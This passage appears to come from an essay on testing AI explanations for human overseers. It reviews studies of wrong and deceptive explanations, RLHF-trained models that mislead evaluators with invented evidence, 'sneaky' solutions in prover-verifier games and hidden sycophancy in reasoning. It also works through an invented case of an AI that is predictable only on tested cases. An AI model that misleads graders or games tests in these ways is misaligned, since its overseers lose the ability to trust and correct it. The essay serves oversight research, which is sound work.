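People who had read wrong explanations did 9 points worse alone than people who had read correct ones. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect, a term psychologists use when false information distorts people's memory of an event. They count the difference as significant (P = 0.085 after correcting for several comparisons), but only because they set the threshold at 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. The margin of error, calculated from their test statistic, is about 10 points either way.

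People shown wrong explanations did 12 points better working on their own than the group without AI, so the experiment does not show that wrong explanations are worse than no help. They probably improved because twelve correctly labelled buildings are useful practice whatever text accompanies them. They did only 2 points worse than people who had seen just the answers, a difference that could easily be chance. If the experiment had compared wrong explanations only with no AI, the explanations would have looked like good teaching. The comparison with the answers-only group shows that they contributed nothing.

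A second measure gave clearer evidence that wrong explanations had done harm. After the test, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions. People who had read wrong explanations averaged 54.6 per cent, significantly below the 62.4 per cent average of people who had seen only the answers. The first group may have learned to recognise the buildings while picking up false ideas about why each belonged to its style. Such ideas could mislead an overseer later, in a case the labels did not cover.

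### Deceptive explanations

An explanation can also argue for a wrong answer. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the argument from the effect of the answer. The analysis covers 589 people who rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI and could then change their ratings. Some people saw only a label, true or false. Others also read a reason written by GPT-3, which the researchers had prompted to complete sentences such as "This is FALSE because". Everyone received some honest feedback and some deceptive feedback.

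A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects considerably, by 0.32 and 0.72 points. Most of the harm still came from the label, just as most of the harm among the medical students came from GPT-4o's advice without explanations.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. That comparison was not preregistered, and the difference may arise because someone who already believes a true headline can't raise their rating much when an honest explanation confirms it. The study also used GPT-3, which is long out of date, and newer models may well deceive better.

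Their method is useful to anyone who needs a wrong explanation as a control. They confirmed that the honest and deceptive explanations did not differ statistically in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so people could not tell them apart by style. They also recorded whether each explanation's reasons, if true, would support its conclusion. People found deceptive explanations less credible when the reasons would not support the conclusion. A wrong explanation with bad logic will therefore make a test look more sensitive than it is, because readers will reject it without learning anything about the AI. "The rule averages deposits over twelve months" is a good control for the bank because it is as clear and sensible as the true explanation.

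People who cannot check an answer are especially vulnerable to misleading explanations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) simulated this by having people judge a model's answers with no way to verify them. The model's reasoning, summaries of it and explanations written afterwards could all make wrong answers harder to detect. Explanations that gave points for and against the answer produced the least false trust, and people still detected errors well. But opposing arguments made no significant difference to the fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind study, so testers who like this format should add a group that receives it and measure the effect.

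### Comparing a model's explanations with an expert's

In 2025, researchers tested whether language models could write explanations that teach people a strategy. The 144 participants learned to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible, by choosing a first test that narrows down the possibilities whatever its result. Forty learned only from practice with feedback, another 62 also read explanations written by models, and 42 read short explanations written by experts. The researchers then measured how well people chose tests on their own, and whether they could apply the strategy to water pipes and to searching a list.

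Three language models graded the model-written explanations highly, above hand-made templates from earlier research. Two of these models had also written explanations for the study. But people who read the model-written explanations did no better than people who had only practised. In the planned analysis, the experts' explanations made no significant difference on any of the three tasks either. This makes the result hard to interpret, because the model-written explanations may have been poor, or practice with feedback may have taught people so much that no explanation could add to it.

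The researchers then looked at the 56 people who had done well on their first attempt. Among them, readers of the experts' explanations beat both other groups on the circuits by about one standard deviation, a large difference. The experts had kept to the central rule, while the models had written at length, so capable learners may have found the shorter explanations easier to use. This is plausible, but the trial did not vary length separately. The researchers also divided people in several ways after the planned analysis had found nothing, which gave them a good chance of finding a difference somewhere.

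### A checklist for testers

1. Include controls. The most useful are no explanation and a wrong but sensible one, with an empty one and an expert's if there are enough people. Recruit people who will not go on to oversee the real system, and tell those who read the wrong explanation the truth afterwards, because misinformation can persist after a correction.
2. Test people without the AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, 191 of them with an assistant that already had the answers. Those people did worse than the others once they had to work without it. Overseers who will always have the explanation in front of them can take a second test with it.
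3. Retest after a few days or weeks. About half of the advantage of teach-back in Delft had gone within four days, and most of the experiments above tested people within the hour.
4. Ask about cases that people have not seen, and include some where the true and wrong explanations lead to different answers. For the loan rule, that means applicants like Dana.
5. Decide in advance how many people to test, which groups to compare and which answers to exclude. Report anything found later as a reason for another test.

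## What happens when an AI is trained to pass the test

A developer can use any of these tests to train an AI as well as to check it. The AI writes many explanations, the test scores each one, and training makes the AI more likely to write the kinds that scored well. A rising score might mean that the explanations have become more informative, or that the AI has learned to exploit a weakness in the test. Researchers call this problem Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once it becomes a target.

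Suppose the company that supplies the bank's AI trains it to explain loan rules. The company could reward approval, a grader's verdict or correct predictions, and a bad explanation could earn each of them:

| What the training rewards | How the AI could earn it without informing anyone |
|---|---|
| Managers approve of the explanation | It says that the rule "reflects each applicant's ability to repay", which sounds sensible |
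| A grader, often another AI, marks it as correct | It says that the rule averages deposits over twelve months, and the grader misses the mistake |
| Managers correctly predict the rule's decisions | It gives away the decisions in the test, or the AI proposes a rule that is easier to guess |

A clear and true explanation could also earn all three rewards, so the score alone doesn't show which kind of explanation the AI has learned to write.

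### Training for approval

AI companies train most chatbots partly on human approval, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to imitate their judgements, and training steers the first model towards outputs the reward model scores highly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this affects the people who check the outputs. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the programs, they replaced the reward model with two easy automatic tests, because their human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. After training, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

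People approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more correct. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
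| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often. In the experiment with the fictional model Theta, people relied less on wrong answers that came with contradictions, so this training made a useful warning sign less common. The programs also became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

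These results need a large correction. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* re-examined the code and found that the reward models never received the stories, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The model being trained received stories cut so short that about 86 to 88 per cent lacked the information needed to answer the question, so it could learn to sound convincing but not to answer correctly.

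The re-examiners repeated the training for the second row of the table with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original experiment. They blame only the missing text for the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell. That is doubtful, because the pattern did not return when they removed the text again but kept the newer model and their other changes. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the improved model's remaining wrong answers would fool more people or fewer.

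The researchers who re-examined the experiment still accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen's team defended the missing text as realistic, since evaluators with little time can't check a long document either. On that view, the experiment shows what can happen when the people or models giving approval can't check what they are rating. A credit manager who rates explanations without access to the rule's code would be in that position. When Wen's team rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often.

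### Training for a grader's verdict

A grader that knows the right answers avoids part of this problem, but rewarding only right answers can make a model's solutions harder for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for reaching the right answer. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, got worse at telling valid solutions from flawed ones.

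The researchers then tried to keep the solutions checkable by training the model against a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The larger model learns two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

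The sneaky solutions are then used to train the next verifier, making it harder to fool. Over several rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging helpful solutions. By the end, these were about as easy to judge as the model's solutions had been before this training, and the model was much better at maths. The contractors' judgements were not used in the training, so this is fairly good evidence that it helped people as well as the verifier.

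The sneaky solutions also became harder for the contractors to judge, although this result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws. If this result holds, a small grader and a person miss some of the same errors. When the grader was instead as large as the model it was checking, the model did well at maths but its solutions were hard to follow.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for the verifier's score alone, whether or not its solution was right. They continued each round until fewer than 20 per cent of the model's answers were correct, then used its solutions to train a better verifier. The verifiers became somewhat harder to fool, but the contractors' accuracy did not change significantly from round to round. This pilot was also flawed, so it is weak evidence that people gained nothing.

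When the researchers trained the model to write checkable solutions, it got about 60 per cent of problems right, compared with 80 per cent when they trained it only for correctness. They call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided most of the loss by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and a "translator" rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check, keeping the same answer. The solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translator 56.9 per cent. Their version of the older method was right only 22.3 per cent of the time, perhaps partly because the model could not work the problem out before writing its solution.

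Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. Even if people did, each translation only justifies an answer that a separate model, the solver, produced. It could help an overseer decide whether the answer is right without showing how the solver reached it.

Both methods need problems with known answers. When the explanation is about an AI's own behaviour, the developer can get those answers by running the AI, which makes correct prediction an attractive training target.

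### Training for correct predictions

The simplest way for a model to exploit a prediction test is to leak the answer in its explanation. In 2020, Hase and colleagues trained models to write explanations that helped another model predict their outputs, and penalised explanations that merely restated the output. Training this way improved leakage-adjusted scores in some settings. Later work trains models on counterfactuals, where leaking the answer is harder.

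Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write step-by-step reasoning that makes their other answers predictable. With planted hints, the method works like this:

1. The researchers make two copies of a question and add a hint to one, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
2. The model reasons about both copies and answers them.
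3. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning for the hinted copy and predicts the answer to the other one.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning, with up to ten attempts to make the simulator predict correctly.
5. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely. The process then repeats, for up to six rounds.

In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and said she thought it wasn't. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed with her, although it gave the opposite answer when she expressed no opinion. Before training, the model's reasoning did not mention her opinion as a cause. After training, the model still deferred to her, but a reader could tell because its reasoning included the sentence "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

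A model could exploit this test by always blaming the hint. The researchers therefore scored the simulator on two things: how often it recognised that a hint had changed the answer (recall), and how often it recognised that a hint had not (specificity). The score is

√(recall × specificity)

so a simulator that always blamed the hint would have perfect recall but a score of zero. Training raised this score by about 35 points. On one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. Predictions made without the reasoning did not improve, so the improvement came from what the model wrote.

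The gain was only about 2 points when the researchers replaced the hints with variations on ordinary benchmark questions, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. They kept only variations where the model and the simulator disagreed about the right answer, so the simulator could not succeed by answering the question itself. On two of the four sets of questions, the reasoning became more useful. On the other two, the gain doesn't show that the explanations got better, because predictions improved even when the simulator saw no reasoning, as a result of the model's answers becoming more consistent.

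One likely reason for the difference between 35 points and 2 is that a planted hint is a single, known cause. The model can reveal it in one sentence, as the rewriting instructions required. For an ordinary question, no single sentence is enough, and the reasoning has to convey something more general about how the model answers. A developer who tested only planted hints would greatly overestimate what the training had achieved.

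### Training models to predict and explain themselves

*Would this change your answer?* used a wider range of behaviours for training. Its CHIVE pipeline had already measured how thousands of prompt edits changed what models did. The researchers trained two Qwen models on these results in two ways.

In the first, a model saw one of its own conversations and a proposed edit, and predicted, yes or no, whether the edit would change its behaviour. Both models improved on new conversations, on conversations from a different source, and on planted hints that had not appeared in training. On the new conversations, they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same material.

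Users had given their opinion on a moral question, and the researchers asked each model whether its verdict would have been different without that opinion. Before training, the smaller model always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82 per cent of cases where the verdict would have changed and in 9 per cent of cases where it would not. The larger model changed much less, from never answering yes to doing so in 11 per cent of the cases where the verdict would have changed.

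The second kind of training taught the models to write open-ended explanations, which would be more useful to an overseer who doesn't know what to ask. The training examples were reports that listed the causes of a behaviour, with an experiment and a measured result for each. When asked to explain its moral verdicts after this training, the smaller model cited the user's opinion in 84 per cent of cases where it had affected the verdict, but also in 82 per cent of cases where it had not. It had learned to name a likely cause, but not to tell when that cause applied. The larger model was better at telling the cases apart, citing the user's opinion in 61 per cent of cases where it had mattered and 31 per cent where it had not.

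The researchers also gave the explanations to five other models, which used them to predict the effects of edits. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference. Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest readers and misled the strongest, because they confidently described specific edits and effects but were often wrong. A weak reader makes so many mistakes that a partly correct explanation can still help, but a strong reader already predicts well, so a wrong explanation is more likely to replace a correct prediction. The format may have added to the problem, since a model can imitate a report full of experimental results without running any experiments.

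No people read these explanations, so it is unclear whether a credit manager would respond like the weak readers or the strong ones. The result shows that a developer who checked the training with a single weak model could conclude that it had worked. More encouragingly, when a behaviour had a single clear trigger, the trained models named it more often. But the researchers treat this finding as preliminary because the same pipeline produced both the training examples and the answers used for the check.

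Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to say how their answers would change if a cue, such as a hint, were removed. The correct explanations described each model as it was before training. To limit changes in behaviour, the researchers penalised each model for answering differently from its original version.

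Some answers changed anyway, so it was possible to check whether the trained models were just repeating what they had been taught. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the main model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79 and 82 per cent of the time on two tasks about agreeing with users, and 63 per cent on a task about refusing requests. Without the penalty, its behaviour changed more and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

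This is good evidence that such training can teach a model more than imitation, at least for questions about removing one known cue. In CHIVE, a similar penalty did not improve predictions when applied to the smaller model. Either way, the tester should rerun the AI after training to get a new answer key, because the old answers may no longer be right.

### When only the tested behaviour is predictable

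An AI that can change its behaviour has another way to do well on a prediction test. Suppose the supplier's AI both writes loan rules and explains them, and its reward depends on how well managers predict the rules' decisions. The test includes only salaried applicants. Here are invented results for three AIs that have learned to do well on it in different ways:

| Correct predictions | Before training | Better explanation | Simpler rule for everyone | Simpler rule for salaried applicants only |
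|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried, without explanation | 61% | 61% | 84% | 84% |
| Salaried, with explanation | 63% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Seasonal workers, with explanation | 55% | 82% | 85% | 40% |

All three reach 86 per cent on the test. The comparison without explanations shows that only the first has learned to explain better. It doesn't distinguish between the other two, because they differ only in how they treat seasonal workers, whom the test leaves out. The AI in the last column might apply a simple income limit to people with salaries and a complicated formula to everyone else. Managers who had learned to expect the income limit would then do worse with seasonal workers than they did before training.

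This wouldn't require any intention to deceive. If the reward depends only on salaried applicants, nothing in the training discourages odd decisions about other applicants. A more capable model might also learn to recognise test questions and behave simply when answering them, which would be harder to discover.

None of these experiments found a model that was predictable only on tested cases, but they did find some of the changes that could lead to one. Training made answers more consistent in the work by Hase and Potts and changed behaviour in the work by Guo and colleagues. Even when an AI becomes simpler for everyone, the bank should check whether its decisions are still good, because a rule that refuses every applicant is also perfectly predictable.

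### Defences and their limits

The supplier can hold some questions out of training and use them only for testing. This catches an AI that has learned the answers to particular questions, but new questions of the same kind may share the same weakness. Hase and Potts trained a model with six kinds of hint and held out six others, and the model improved on those too. However, training on hints did not help with variations on ordinary questions, nor did training on those variations help with hints. In a separate test, the score rose from 34 to 72 for hints that argued for an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for hints that argued against one. The supplier should therefore hold out whole kinds of case, such as all seasonal workers, although it can't hold out kinds that nobody has thought of.

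Testing people who play no part in training can reveal whether explanations exploit a flaw in an AI grader. If people don't share the flaw, their scores won't rise with the grader's. Human scores cannot rule out weaknesses that people and the grader share, as the sneaky maths solutions suggest. They also become less reliable each time the supplier uses them to choose between versions of the AI. Suppose the supplier trains 20 equally good versions and collects 100 predictions from managers for each. If the true accuracy is 63 per cent, each score has a margin of error of about 9.5 points, as in the bank's test of its 20 managers, and the best of the 20 scores will on average be about 9 points too high. The supplier would report about 72 per cent for an AI whose explanations are no better than the others'. Testing a new group of managers only after the supplier has chosen a version would remove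 this upward bias.

The bank can check the trained AI with a different kind of test from the one its training rewarded. If training rewards correct predictions, the bank can use an error-catching test, and if training rewards approval, it can use either a prediction test or an error-catching test. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, the outputs did well on approval but badly on error-catching, so the second test revealed a problem that the approval ratings had missed. However, two tests that use the same applicants have the same gaps, and passing both doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

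The loan rule is a short piece of code, so the bank can also run it on a million made-up applicants, with every pattern of income it can think of, and look for groups whose decisions do not fit the explanation. A language model accepts any text as input, so a similar search would cover only a tiny part of what users might ask it.
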